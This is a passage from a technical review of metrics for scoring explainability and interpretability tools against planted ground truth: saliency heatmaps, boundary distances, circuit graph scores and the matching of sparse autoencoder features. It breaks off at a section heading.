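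The heatmap with a single lit pixel scores perfectly on both precision-like metrics, although it misses 1,023 of the patch's 1,024 pixels. The third heatmap ranks the pixels perfectly but has almost no contrast, so its rank accuracy is 1 and its mass accuracy is at chance. In the fourth, one stray pixel halves the mass accuracy and reduces the pointing-game score to 0, but barely affects rank accuracy. Arras and colleagues saw a milder form of this in practice, where mass accuracy varied more from image to image than rank accuracy, which they attribute to a few very high values outside the object.

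The uniform heatmap gives the chance level. If the planted region filled 60% of the image, the same heatmap would score 0.6 in every column without containing any information. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case in *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. They planted 15 types of disturbance in simulated voltage waveforms of 640 samples and scored heatmaps by mass accuracy and by IoU with the cutoff set to the disturbance's length. For eight of the types, nearly every method had an IoU of about 0.997. If a disturbance covers 639 of the 640 samples, even a heatmap that leaves out the wrong sample has an IoU of 638 / 640 ≈ 0.997. Chen and colleagues therefore also averaged the scores over only the other seven types.

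The pointing game has another weakness in photographs, where the main object is often in the middle. Arras and colleagues note that a baseline that always points to the center already does well. Placing the planted region at random removes this advantage, because the center pixel then falls inside the 32-pixel patch only about 3% of the time.

### Coarse grids

Many heatmap methods don't compute a value for each pixel. Grad-CAM, one of the most widely used, works on the grid of a late network layer and enlarges the result. A 7 × 7 grid on the 224-pixel image has cells 32 pixels wide, the same width as the patch. If the patch is centered on a corner where four cells meet, each cell contains a quarter of it. Selecting k of these cells gives:

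$$\text{IoU} = \frac{256k}{1{,}024 + 768k}$$

The IoU is 0.14 for one cell and rises to 0.25 for all four. Adding any other cell lowers it, so no heatmap made of whole cells can score above 0.25, however accurately the tool reflects the network. If the patch lined up exactly with one cell, the same tool could score 1.

Smoothing makes the result depend on the cutoff instead. Grad-CAM usually enlarges its grid by interpolating between cell centers. If the four cells have equal values and their neighbors are zero, the smoothed heatmap has a flat top that happens to match the patch exactly. The IoU is then 1 with a cutoff at the maximum and 0.28 with a cutoff at half the maximum. Mass accuracy is 0.25 with or without smoothing.

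Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) argue in *SVD-Fusion CAM* that the number of grid cells a target covers limits the precision of any method that works on that grid. They estimate that finer layers start to matter when a target covers fewer than about four cells. In their experiments, combining layers of different resolution raised pointing-game accuracy by 21 points for the smallest objects and 1 point for the largest. An experimenter who plants small patches is therefore also testing grid size, and should report the cell size alongside the patch size.

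### Why two benchmarks stopped penalizing omissions

Arras and colleagues chose mass accuracy and rank accuracy over IoU for CLEVR-XAI because a network may rely on only part of an object. They write that both metrics assume only that most of the attribution lies on the object. For the same reason, Clark and colleagues wanted their scores for the T and L shapes of XAI-TRIS to emphasize false positives over misses. They moved rank accuracy to an appendix and based their main results on mass accuracy and the earth mover's distance, which measures how far attribution would have to move to match the ground-truth region.

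Only mass accuracy fully avoids penalizing a heatmap for omitting patch pixels that the network doesn't use. Suppose the network uses 256 of the patch's 1,024 pixels and a heatmap marks exactly those. Its mass accuracy is 1, but its rank accuracy is about 0.26, because the evaluator fills the other 768 of the top 1,024 places with pixels that have no attribution. Rank accuracy therefore penalizes omissions, contrary to what Arras and colleagues suggest.

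### What the benchmarks found

CLEVR-XAI has 10,000 images, with 39,761 questions about a single object and 100,000 questions that are more complex. Arras and colleagues trained a network that answered 98.2% of the single-object questions correctly and compared ten explanation methods on its correct answers. They scored each heatmap against the object the question was about and, as a weaker check, against all the objects in the scene.

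| Method | Mass, target object | Rank, target object | Mass, all objects | Rank, all objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.34 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.39 |

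On the target object, the mass and rank scores put the six methods in nearly the same order, which Arras and colleagues take as a sign that both scores are suitable. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the network's output back through its layers and divides it among the neurons that contributed, comes first by both. The scores agree less well on all objects, where SmoothGrad is third by mass and last by rank, while Grad-CAM is last by mass and fourth by rank.

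Integrated gradients put 97% of its attribution on objects, but 26% of the total was on objects other than the target. Some of that 26% may be correct. To answer a question about "the tiny cyan sphere", a network has to identify that object, perhaps by comparing it with others. Arras and colleagues argue that questions about color can be answered only from the target, and their scores hardly changed when they used only those questions. But even a color question requires the network to identify the right object first.

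Grad-CAM ranks last partly because of target size. When Arras and colleagues kept only targets of at least 1,000 pixels, its mass accuracy rose from 0.09 to 0.29 and its rank accuracy from 0.17 to 0.55. A coarse grid would produce this pattern.

A method's settings mattered as much as the choice of method. Integrated gradients compares the image with a baseline image, and its mass accuracy was 0.27 with the usual black baseline and 0.71 with a gray one that resembled the scenes' background. Arras and colleagues chose each method's settings using the benchmark's ground truth, which researchers don't have when they explain an ordinary network, so the table shows the best each method can do when the answer is known.

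Clark and colleagues tested 16 methods on three types of network, with four tasks and three kinds of background. They also scored four baselines that don't use the network: two edge detectors, random noise and the image itself. No method was best overall. Smooth backgrounds lowered most scores. The paper explains this by suppressor variables, but a method that highlights a suppressor can be describing the network correctly.

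Clark and colleagues found that, on smooth backgrounds, an edge detector called the Laplace filter outperformed nearly every explanation method in two of the tasks, one in which the shapes moved and rotated and one in which the label depended on both shapes. The filter uses no information from the network. It scored well because the shapes had the sharpest edges in the picture, and Clark and colleagues acknowledge that the shapes in the moving task stood out more than real objects usually do. A high overlap score on such images is therefore weak evidence that a tool has identified what the network uses, unless the tool also beats an edge detector.

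A method could also get a perfect score in three of the four tasks by memorizing one heatmap, because the positions are fixed and the reference is the same for every image. Two methods that tend to reproduce the complete planted pattern did best in the task with both shapes, and worse when the shape moved.

### The cost of ignoring omissions

Mass accuracy rewards a tool for leaving out pixels that probably belong to the region. If pixel i belongs to the region with probability p_i and receives a share w_i of the total attribution, the expected mass accuracy is the sum of w_i p_i. This sum is highest when all the attribution is on the single most probable pixel. A tool that assigns a probability of 90% to one pixel and 89% to each of a thousand others gets its best expected score by reporting only the first.

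A developer can get some of this benefit without changing the method, by raising the attributions to a power. Suppose a heatmap has the value 2 in the patch and 1 elsewhere, giving a mass accuracy of 0.04. Squaring every value raises this to 0.08, the fourth power to 0.25 and the eighth to 0.84, while rank accuracy stays at 1. Arras and colleagues may have seen this effect when they tried ten ways of combining a pixel's three color channels into one number. Those that summed the squares gave the highest mass accuracy, while taking the largest absolute value gave the highest rank accuracy.

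Ignoring omissions also makes sense only if the network could have done the task without the missing pixels. In the XOR task of XAI-TRIS, an accurate network has to use both shapes, so a heatmap that marks only the T is wrong, even though its mass accuracy is 1. The evaluator can catch this by calculating the share of attribution on each shape and requiring some on both. More generally, each cue that the network must use needs its own check, but redundant cues and individual pixels within a cue do not.

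Chen and colleagues show that the choice of metric can determine the outcome of a comparison. They computed heatmaps for a single network and for three ways of averaging over many versions of it. The values below are averages over the seven harder types of disturbance.

| Model | Mass accuracy | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| MC dropout | 0.184 | 0.252 |
| Single network | 0.173 | 0.257 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.165 | 0.257 |
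| Deep ensemble | 0.147 | 0.299 |

The order by mass accuracy is the reverse of the order by IoU, though two of the IoU values differ by less than 0.001. The explanation methods also ranked differently under the two metrics. Occlusion, which covers a stretch of the signal and records how the output changes, had the highest IoU of three methods (0.30) and the lowest mass accuracy (0.15). LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered inputs, had the highest mass accuracy (0.41) with an IoU of 0.22.

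Another comparison by Chen and colleagues shows the cause. For the deep ensemble of five networks, they replaced the average of the five heatmaps with a low quantile, which keeps attribution only where the networks agree. The networks agreed on the core of a disturbance but disagreed near its start and end, so the low quantile concentrated attribution in the core, and mass accuracy rose from 0.147 to 0.193. IoU fell from 0.299 to 0.273 because its calculation always selects as many samples as the disturbance contains. With the ends suppressed, more of the selected samples came from outside the disturbance.

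The average is better for an engineer who wants to know when a disturbance began and ended, while the quantile is better for one who wants a place to start looking. Seeing this difference requires both scores.

### Negative attributions and scaling

Many methods give negative attributions to pixels that lowered the output. Suppose a heatmap has a total of +100 inside the patch, and +50 and −80 outside. The mass accuracy depends on what the evaluator does with the signs:

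- Keeping them gives 100 / 70 = 1.43, which is impossible for a share.
- Dropping the negative values gives 100 / 150 = 0.67.
- Taking absolute values gives 100 / 230 = 0.43.

Clark et al. and Chen et al. take absolute values, while Arras et al. let each method use whichever treatment suited it best. If the localization claim is that certain pixels affected the output, absolute values are right, because a pixel that lowered the output affected it too. If the claim is that certain pixels counted as evidence for a class, the evaluator should drop the negative values. Attributions can also cancel across color channels. A pixel with attributions of +3, −3 and 0 in its three channels sums to zero, although two of its channels mattered.

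Multiplying a heatmap by a positive constant changes none of the four basic scores, as long as the cutoff for IoU is relative to the heatmap. But subtracting a constant changes mass accuracy. Min-max scaling, a common step, subtracts the lowest value and divides by the new maximum. It raises mass accuracy from 0.02 to 1 for the heatmap with 1.1 in the patch and 1 elsewhere.

Min-max scaling can also lower the mass accuracy of a signed heatmap. For example, if a heatmap is +1 in the patch, −1 at a single pixel outside it and 0 everywhere else, dropping the negative value gives a mass accuracy of 1. Min-max scaling instead turns every 0 into 0.5, which reduces mass accuracy to 0.04. Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by using min-max scaling only for display.

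Baer's software package includes *normalized attribution correspondence*, a score that doesn't change when a constant is added to the heatmap or the heatmap is rescaled. It subtracts the heatmap's mean, divides by its standard deviation and averages the result over the planted region. The low-contrast heatmap reaches the maximum for the 32-pixel patch, 6.9, while the one with a single lit pixel scores 0.2. A stray pixel can still greatly lower the score by inflating the standard deviation.

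### When soft and hard scores disagree

Mass accuracy is a soft score because it uses the raw attributions, while thresholded IoU is a hard one. Most scores can take either form. The hard version of mass accuracy is the precision of the pixels above the cutoff. For the soft version of IoU that Karagoz and colleagues use, the evaluator scales the heatmap between 0 and 1, then divides the attribution inside the region by the region's size plus the attribution outside it:

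$$\text{soft IoU} = \frac{\sum_{i \in R} A_i}{K + \sum_{i \notin R} A_i}$$

Here even the overall brightness matters. A heatmap with 0.5 throughout the patch and 0 elsewhere gets 0.5, although its hard IoU is 1.

Karagoz and colleagues studied how much such choices change the result. They describe an evaluation as a combination of five things: the explanation method, the form of the reference, the metric, the soft or hard version, and the cutoff if there is one. They used four datasets:

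- 1,400 two-dimensional images of circles, squares and triangles
- 1,400 three-dimensional volumes with spheres, cubes and pyramids
- 6,000 MRI slices for classifying brain tumors
- 1,110 chest CT scans, of which 50 test scans had annotations

They derived four references from each object's outline: the full region, its boundary, its bounding box and a small point in the middle. The metrics were IoU, the pointing game, mass accuracy, its complement (the share of attribution outside the reference) and the Hausdorff distance, which measures how far apart two shapes are. They left the complement out of the rankings because it repeats mass accuracy.

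To choose the explanation methods, they first described the heatmaps of 15 candidates by how much of the attribution lies on the edge of the highlighted area and how evenly it spreads within small blocks of the image. Neither property requires a reference. Grad-CAM and its relatives produced compact blobs on every dataset, while integrated gradients produced more scattered heatmaps whose character changed between datasets. They kept four methods that differ in these respects: Grad-CAM, guided Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and saliency, which is the plain gradient.

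For each method, Karagoz and colleagues ranked the four references by average standardized score, once with soft metrics and once with hard metrics that kept the top 10% of attributions. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Four references form six pairs, so a τ of 0.67 means that five pairs are in the same order in both rankings.

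The average τ was 0.67 for the two-dimensional shapes, 0.42 for both the brain scans and the three-dimensional shapes, and −0.17 for the chest scans, where an average of 2.5 of the six pairs agreed. The top-ranked reference changed for one of the four methods on the two-dimensional shapes and the brain scans, for two on the three-dimensional shapes, and for three on the chest scans. Soft metrics tended to favor bounding boxes with IoU, points with the pointing game, and boundaries with mass accuracy. Hard metrics shifted the preference toward points with the pointing game.

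The published scores of the four methods add up to zero for every reference, so each score measures how a method compares with the other three. A method's top-ranked reference is therefore the one on which it does best relative to the others, though it may still do badly there. For example, saliency's top-ranked reference on the two-dimensional shapes is points, where its score of −0.85 is the lowest of the four methods.

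Someone choosing a tool would rather know whether the order of the methods changes. We can work this out from the same published scores by ranking the four methods on each reference:

| Dataset | τ between rankings of references (published) | τ between rankings of methods (calculated) | References on which the best method changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional shapes | 0.67 | 0.83 | 1 of 4 |
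| Brain scans | 0.42 | 0.58 | 4 of 4 |
| Three-dimensional shapes | 0.42 | 0.17 | 3 of 4 |
| Chest scans | −0.17 | 0.42 | 1 of 4 |

Switching from soft to hard metrics changed the winner in nine of the 16 cases. On every reference for the brain scans, the winner changed from guided Grad-CAM to Grad-CAM. The chest scans have the worst published agreement but look much better by this comparison. Their negative τ is also fragile, because it comes from 50 scans and some of the differences behind it are tiny, such as soft scores of 1.07, 1.06 and 1.03 for saliency on three of the references. Karagoz and colleagues repeated the rankings on 1,000 random resamples of the images and found them mostly stable, but their published resampling results cover only the soft metrics.

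### How much the cutoff matters

Karagoz and colleagues also varied the cutoff for the hard metrics from the top 1% of attributions to the whole image. The Hausdorff distance changed most, IoU, precision and its complement were moderately sensitive, and the pointing game was the most stable. On the brain scans, the pointing game still changed at small cutoffs for most combinations, although its formula uses only the highest pixel and so shouldn't depend on the cutoff. The cutoff must have affected the calculation in some way that the formula doesn't include. Compact heatmaps were more stable than diffuse ones, which lose their weaker attributions as the cutoff tightens.

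IoU depends on the cutoff as well as the ranking. For the 32-pixel patch, a perfect ranking gets an IoU of 0.49 if the evaluator keeps the top 1% of pixels, 0.41 at 5% and 0.20 at 10%. It can score close to 1 only if the cutoff is near the true prevalence of 2%, and with real heatmaps no one knows the prevalence in advance.

Two of the stability results that Karagoz and colleagues report are less reassuring than they seem. The first is that point references give more stable scores. On the two-dimensional images, the point is a disk of about 13 pixels, while the top 10% of the image has about 5,000. Even a perfect heatmap would have an IoU of only 0.003, so the score can barely vary. The second is the range of cutoffs, listed for each combination, over which the score stays close to its final value. The final value is the score when the evaluator keeps the whole image. For IoU and precision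 this equals the prevalence, so scores in the "stable" range are close to chance.

Their advice to report how scores change with the cutoff is sound, but their recommendation to match the metric to the heatmap's shape is riskier. An evaluator who grades compact heatmaps by overlap and scattered ones by their peaks is scoring each tool on the metric that suits it best, and can no longer use the scores to compare tools. Evaluators should choose the metric based on the localization claim and use the same one for every tool.

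The study compares configurations only with one another, so it can't show which is right. Karagoz and colleagues say that a high score doesn't establish that a heatmap is faithful to the network. That requires other evidence, such as deleting the highlighted pixels to see whether the output changes. To find out which metric to trust, an experimenter would need heatmaps of known quality. One could take the correct heatmap for a network whose relevant pixels are known from ablation, then damage it step by step by removing pixels, adding stray ones or blurring it. A suitable metric's score would fall with each step of the kind of damage that matters for the claim.

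## Boundary and distance scores

If a heatmap marks a 32 × 32 square that doesn't overlap the planted 32 × 32 patch, the IoU is 0 whether the square is directly beside the patch or on the far side of the image. Distance scores distinguish these cases by measuring how far the marked region is from the patch. Most compare only the boundaries of the two regions, which causes other problems.

### What each score measures

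Let A be the boundary pixels of the tool's answer, B the boundary pixels of the planted region, and d(a, B) the distance from pixel a to the nearest pixel in B. The *Hausdorff distance* is the largest distance from any pixel in either set to the other set:

$$\text{HD} = \max\Big\{\max_{a \in A} d(a, B),\; \max_{b \in B} d(b, A)\Big\}$$

The Hausdorff distance is 32 pixels for the copy beside the patch and 150 for the copy shifted by 150 pixels, so it separates near misses from far ones, which fixes the main defect of plain overlap. But a single pixel can determine the result. The 95th-percentile version, *HD95*, replaces the maximum distance in each direction with the 95th percentile, so a few outliers don't count.

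The *average symmetric surface distance* (ASSD) uses every boundary pixel:

$$\text{ASSD} = \frac{\sum_{a \in A} d(a, B) + \sum_{b \in B} d(b, A)}{|A| + |B|}$$

The longer boundary dominates this average. A scattered heatmap has a very long boundary because every isolated pixel adds to it. The *mean average surface distance* (MASD) gives the two boundaries equal weight by averaging over each one separately and then taking the mean of the two results. If a heatmap covers the patch and also marks 1,000 isolated pixels 50 pixels away, the ASSD is 40 and the MASD is 22.

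The *normalized surface distance* (NSD) comes from radiotherapy, where doctors have to correct an automatic outline by hand. *Deep learning to achieve clinically applicable segmentation of head and neck anatomy* (2018) introduced it as "surface Dice". An outline that is slightly wrong almost everywhere can have a good Dice score and still take a long time to correct, while one large error in a single place lowers Dice more but is quick to fix. NSD is the share of the two boundaries that lies within a tolerance τ of the other:

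$$\text{NSD} = \frac{|\{a \in A : d(a, B) \le \tau\}| + |\{b \in B : d(b, A) \le \tau\}|}{|A| + |B|}$$

*Boundary IoU* (Cheng, Girshick and colleagues, 2021) addresses another problem with IoU, which penalizes the same outline error much less on a large object than on a small one. The paper compared pairs of human annotations of a refrigerator and of a wing with less than a hundredth of its area. The annotators disagreed about the outlines by similar amounts, but the IoU was 0.97 for the refrigerator and 0.81 for the wing. Boundary IoU keeps only the part of each region within d pixels of its own boundary and calculates the IoU of these two bands. It gave 0.87 for the refrigerator and 0.81 for the wing.

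Boundary IoU also drops sharply when the grid is coarse. Cheng and colleagues shrank correct outlines to 28 × 28 pixels and enlarged them again, much as Grad-CAM enlarges its grid. On large objects, a detection score based on ordinary IoU was still 95 out of 100, while the version that also uses Boundary IoU fell to 73. A heatmap should lose marks for this only if it is meant to show the object's exact outline, rather than roughly which object mattered.

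The tolerance needs a different justification in planted tests. Cheng and colleagues set d to 2% of the image diagonal because expert annotators agreed well with each other at that setting. A planted patch has an exact outline, so the tolerance can only represent how much imprecision a user would accept. A large tolerance makes the score almost useless on small patches. With a tolerance of 16 pixels, a 32-pixel patch shifted sideways by 16 pixels has an NSD of 1, although its IoU with the original is 0.33.

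### A stray pixel and an outline

Two constructed heatmaps show how much these scores can differ. The first marks every pixel of the patch and one stray pixel 150 pixels away. The second marks only the outermost layer of the patch, 124 of its 1,024 pixels. In the table, a region's boundary is its outermost layer of pixels, and the band for Boundary IoU is 6 pixels deep, about 2% of the diagonal of a 224 × 224 image.

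| Score | Patch and one stray pixel | Outline only |
|---|---|---|
| IoU | 0.999 | 0.12 |
| Hausdorff distance | 150 | 0 |
| HD95 | 0 | 0 |
| ASSD | 0.60 | 0 |
| MASD | 0.60 | 0 |
| NSD, tolerance of 2 pixels | 0.996 | 1 |
| Boundary IoU, band of 6 pixels | 0.998 | 0.20 |

The Hausdorff distance is the misleading score for the stray pixel, because one wrong pixel in 1,025 is a trivial error if the claim is about which region mattered. It would be appropriate only if a single false location were a serious problem, for example because an engineer has to inspect every place the tool marks.

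The outline is a more serious problem because it gets a perfect result on five of the seven scores while leaving out 88% of the patch. Those five scores use only the boundary, which is the same for the patch and its outline. Reinke and colleagues show the same failure with outlined objects that have holes. Boundary IoU is below 1 here only because the outline is thinner than the band. An outline 6 pixels thick has a Boundary IoU of 1 and an ordinary IoU of 0.61. Cheng and colleagues recognize this weakness and recommend reporting the lower of the two scores.

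### Heatmaps that behave like edge detectors

Some widely used attribution methods produce maps much like this outline. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, noticed that these methods' heatmaps looked like the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use the network. To test whether the heatmaps depended on what the network had learned, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. In a second test, they trained the network to memorize shuffled training labels. A heatmap that explains the network should change in both tests.

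Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, which keeps only the positive gradients on the way back through the network, gave almost the same heatmap with random weights as with trained ones. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation maps, did too.

With random weights, integrated gradients still showed the outline of a bird. The ranking of pixels by absolute attribution stayed similar, but the ranking by signed attribution lost all similarity almost at once. Benchmarks often take absolute values before scoring. This discards the signs, which were the part of the map that depended most clearly on the trained weights.

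Adebayo and colleagues explain the edges with a network that has a single convolutional layer. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby filter positions are active. Within a uniform area, such as a planted patch of constant brightness, the pattern of activity is the same everywhere, so every pixel gets the same gradient. The pattern changes at an edge, so the edge stands out even if the filter is random.

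Later work weakened the verdict on individual methods. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modified two of the methods so that most of the input's outline disappeared when the weights were random. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) then found that the outcome of the randomization tests depends on the images. On images with more than one object, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation passed as well as the plain gradient did. This makes sense because a map of edges looks right for any network when the image contains a single object. Researchers still run the original test, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

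Planted tests should include a second object with equally sharp edges but no influence on the label, because an edge detector will mark both objects. CLEVR-XAI has such distractors, and guided backpropagation did better there than the plain gradient, even though it fails a randomization test. Failing that test therefore doesn't prove that a method localizes badly.

If a network recognizes a square only by its edges, an outline is the correct answer and the IoU of 0.12 is too low. The experimenter can test this by altering the interior pixels and checking whether the output changes.

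### Different software, different values

All the scores in the table depend on how a program finds the boundary. *Understanding implementation pitfalls of distance-based metrics for image segmentation* (Podobnik and Vrtovec, 2024) compared 11 open-source packages on 80 pairs of tumor outlines in mammograms and 1,559 pairs of 3D organ outlines. The packages agreed on Dice apart from rounding. They mostly agreed on the Hausdorff distance too, except for one package that ignores the physical size of a pixel. The other distance scores varied widely between packages.

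One cause is that packages use different definitions under the same name. Suppose a heatmap marks the patch perfectly but also marks eight isolated pixels, each 150 pixels away. The table gives this heatmap's HD95 under three definitions. For each definition, it also gives the average difference between a package that uses it and Google DeepMind's package on the mammograms, with pixels 1 mm wide.

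| Definition of HD95 | Package | Patch with eight stray pixels | Average difference on mammograms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger of the two directions' 95th percentiles | MONAI | 150 | −2.8 mm |
| Average of the two percentiles | Plastimatch | 75 | −36.7 mm |
| Percentile of all distances pooled | MedPy | 0 | −8.6 mm |

The stray pixels make up 6% of the answer's boundary but only 3% of the two boundaries together, so pooling the boundaries hides them. A lower distance looks better, and MedPy and the DeepMind package differed by up to 116 mm on the mammograms. NSD with a 2 mm tolerance differed by up to 52 percentage points on the mammograms. Podobnik and Vrtovec conclude that researchers could report a statistically significant improvement on the same outlines just by switching packages.

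The packages also give different Hausdorff distances for the outline heatmap. MONAI takes the outermost layer of pixels as the boundary, so the distance is 0. Google DeepMind's package places the boundary between pixels, so the outline also has an inner boundary, one pixel from the patch's edge, and the distance is 1. SimpleITK measures from every pixel in the region, including the center of the patch, which is 15 pixels from the outline, so the distance is 15.

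Podobnik and Vrtovec point out that measuring from every pixel makes percentiles and averages less sensitive to boundary errors, because overlapping pixels contribute zeros. They recommend Google DeepMind's package for the Hausdorff and average distances. However, SimpleITK's approach may be better for heatmaps, because a planted reference is a region, and a tool that omits its interior shouldn't get a distance of zero.

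A heatmap with no pixel above the cutoff has no boundary, so its distance to the patch is undefined. Some packages return infinity or an error, but seg-metrics returns 0, the value for a perfect match. Averaging seg-metrics scores over many images could therefore reward a tool for finding nothing. Podobnik and Vrtovec advise handling empty masks outside the package.

A follow-up, *MeshMetrics* (Podobnik and Vrtovec, 2025), replaces the pixel grid with lines and triangles that follow the boundary. On a grid, only certain distances are possible, such as 1, 1.41 and 2 pixels, so NSD jumps as the tolerance passes each of them. The mesh largely removes these jumps. It matters less for planted patches than for organs, because pixels only approximate an organ's smooth surface, whereas the pixels of a planted patch are the exact reference. Measuring heatmaps in pixels also avoids errors from pixel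 size. The conflicting definitions and the treatment of empty answers affect scores for both organs and planted patches.

### Where distance has a meaning

Distance scores assume that a near miss is better than a distant one. For pixels this is usually true, because a user who looks at a nearby spot will probably see the right object. It is also true for time steps. If a heatmap of a voltage signal marks a disturbance five samples late, an engineer can use the sampling rate to convert the error to milliseconds and judge whether that delay matters.

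Tokens are also ordered, but adjacent tokens may have quite different roles. In "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", GPT-2 Small reads the first year as two tokens, "15" and "17". A tool that marks "to" instead of "17" is one token off but has marked a word with a different function. Token distance also changes when another model splits the text differently. It is more useful for long documents, where marking a token in the right sentence deserves some credit.

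How much a one-layer error matters depends on what the tool is used to locate. The residual stream after layer 6 is the stream after layer 5 plus whatever layer 6 added, so if a tool locates information after layer 6 that was already present after layer 5, the error may be small. Identifying the wrong attention head can be a larger error, even when the correct head is only one layer away, because heads in neighboring layers can have unrelated functions.

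Counting steps through the graph doesn't help. As Bhaskar and colleagues describe, each component takes the outputs of all earlier ones as input, so any two heads in different layers are one edge apart.

### Does a circuit have a boundary?

A boundary score needs regions with an interior, and circuits hardly ever have one. The edges that connect components inside a circuit to components outside it could serve as its boundary. But a head would be in the interior only if the circuit also included everything the head is connected to, which means every component in every other layer. In the hand-made circuit for indirect object identification, all 26 heads connect to heads outside it, so Boundary IoU over these heads is the same as IoU.

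The boundary does matter when testing what a circuit does. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) describes the standard test, in which researchers ablate every edge outside the circuit with values from a corrupted input. These values enter the circuit wherever an outside edge feeds one of its components. If the output stays the same, the boundary is well placed. However, this tests behavior and doesn't measure the distance between two circuits.

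Some circuit definitions set no boundary between edges inside and outside the circuit. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) gives each edge a real number instead of a yes-or-no label and calls the result a soft circuit. A soft circuit is closer to a heatmap over edges, so an evaluator can grade it with ranking scores.

### Graph scores from causal discovery

Researchers in causal discovery, who infer from data which variables influence which others, most commonly score graphs by structural Hamming distance (SHD), the number of pairs of variables whose connection differs between the answer and the true graph. In a transformer, the order of the layers fixes the direction of every edge, so SHD is the number of missing and extra edges. Dividing it by the sum of the two graphs' edge counts gives 1 minus the Dice score. In the example with 100 planted edges and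 120 returned ones, SHD is 60, and 60 / 220 = 0.27.

Without that division, SHD favors tools that return few edges. In this example, a tool that returns nothing has an SHD of 100, while a tool that finds all 100 planted edges and adds 150 wrong ones has a worse SHD of 150.

*Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs* (Peters and Bühlmann, 2013) argues that a causal graph is valuable for predicting what happens when someone intervenes on a variable. To predict the effect of variable i on variable j from observations alone, a researcher can adjust for the direct causes of i, so that a common cause of both doesn't distort the result. If the graph names the wrong direct causes, the prediction can be wrong. SID counts the ordered pairs (i, j) for which this happens.

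In their example, X₁ influences X₂, and both influence Y₁, Y₂ and Y₃. One answer adds an edge from Y₁ to Y₂, and another reverses the edge between X₁ and X₂, so each has an SHD of 1. The extra edge has an SID of 0, because adjusting for an unnecessary variable leaves the predictions correct here, while the reversed edge makes eight of the 20 predictions wrong. The choice of score can also change which method ranks first. With 40 variables and 100 samples, the PC algorithm, a standard method, ranked first by SHD and last by SID.

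Transformers rule out reversed edges, so a tool can only miss edges or add them. Peters and Bühlmann prove that SID is zero exactly when the answer contains every true edge, however many others it adds. (*Sequential Causal Discovery with Noisy Language Model Priors* (2025) states that SID can be zero with some edge directions wrong, which contradicts this proof.) Take a planted circuit that runs from the input to A, from A to B and from B to the output:

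| Answer | SHD | SID | Path recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses the edge from A to B | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Returns all six possible forward edges | 3 | 0 | 1 |

SHD ranks the first answer higher, and SID ranks the second higher. Neither ranking is satisfactory, because the first answer describes a circuit that can't carry the signal and the second is the entire network. Peters and Bühlmann suggest reporting the difference in the number of edges alongside SID, which would show that the second answer includes too many edges.

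The SID of 2 also counts errors that nobody would make about a transformer, where later components can't influence earlier ones. The answer omits the edge from A, so it names no direct cause for B. A researcher who relied on the answer alone would mistake B's correlation with the input and A for an effect of B on them. If the evaluator counts only forward effects, the broken circuit has an SID of 0.

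*A continuous Structural Intervention Distance to compare Causal Graphs* (2023) proposes a distance that fits circuits better. A pair of variables adds nothing to the distance if neither graph has a directed path from one to the other, and adds an amount estimated from data if only one graph does. In the broken circuit, the input and A no longer lead to B or to the output, so four pairs have lost their path. The distance would still be zero for the entire network, so it needs a measure of precision beside it.

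Circuit researchers have made little use of these scores. *Scalable Circuit Learning* used SHD, but the main benchmarks rely on AUROC. There seems to be no published use of SID on a neural circuit. Circuit researchers also rarely need to adjust for common causes, which is the problem SID addresses. Economists and doctors make this adjustment because they often can't run the experiment, but anyone with access to a network's activations can overwrite one and measure the effect directly.

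## Matching learned features to planted features

Pixels, edges and attention heads have fixed labels, so an evaluator can check directly whether the same one appears in both the tool's answer and the planted reference. The latents of a sparse autoencoder don't, because their numbering depends on random initialization. A feature learned as latent 17 in one run may be latent 902 in another. The evaluator therefore has to decide which latent to compare with which planted direction before calculating overlap, and this choice alone can change the grade considerably.

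### Two pairing rules

Both common pairing rules use the cosine similarity between each latent's direction and each planted direction. *Best-match pairing* assigns each latent to the planted direction it is most similar to, so several latents can share the same planted direction. *One-to-one pairing* uses each latent and each planted direction at most once, and the Hungarian algorithm finds the set of pairs with the highest total similarity.

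Suppose an experimenter plants three orthogonal features, "dog", "cat" and "bird", and trains an autoencoder with three latents. Latents A and B both learn "dog", latent C learns "cat", and no latent learns "bird".

| Latent | Cosine with "dog" | Cosine with "cat" | Cosine with "bird" | Best match | One-to-one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | dog, 1.00 | dog, 1.00 |
| B | 0.96 | 0 | 0.28 | dog, 0.96 | bird, 0.28 |
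| C | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | cat, 1.00 | cat, 1.00 |
| Average | | | | 0.99 | 0.76 |

Best-match pairing gives a nearly perfect grade to an autoencoder that missed a third of the features. If pairs with a cosine above 0.8 count as correct, precision is 1 under best-match pairing and 0.67 under one-to-one pairing. One-to-one pairing is safer for a single headline score, because copies can't raise it. Its average is still a little artificial, since latent B scores 0.28 only because it was paired with the leftover feature, "bird".

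Best-match pairing can also run the other way, from each planted direction to its closest latent. In this example the average is again 0.76, because "bird" has no good match. But this version lets one latent match several planted features, so a paper should state which way the matching ran.

An evaluator could instead match each latent with the feature that is active at the same times. The two approaches can produce different matches. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, trained separate autoencoders on the image and text embeddings of vision-language models. For each of 65 object categories, they picked the image latent and the text latent whose activity best indicated the category. The average cosine between the two directions was only 0.49.

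### The scores in SynthSAEBench

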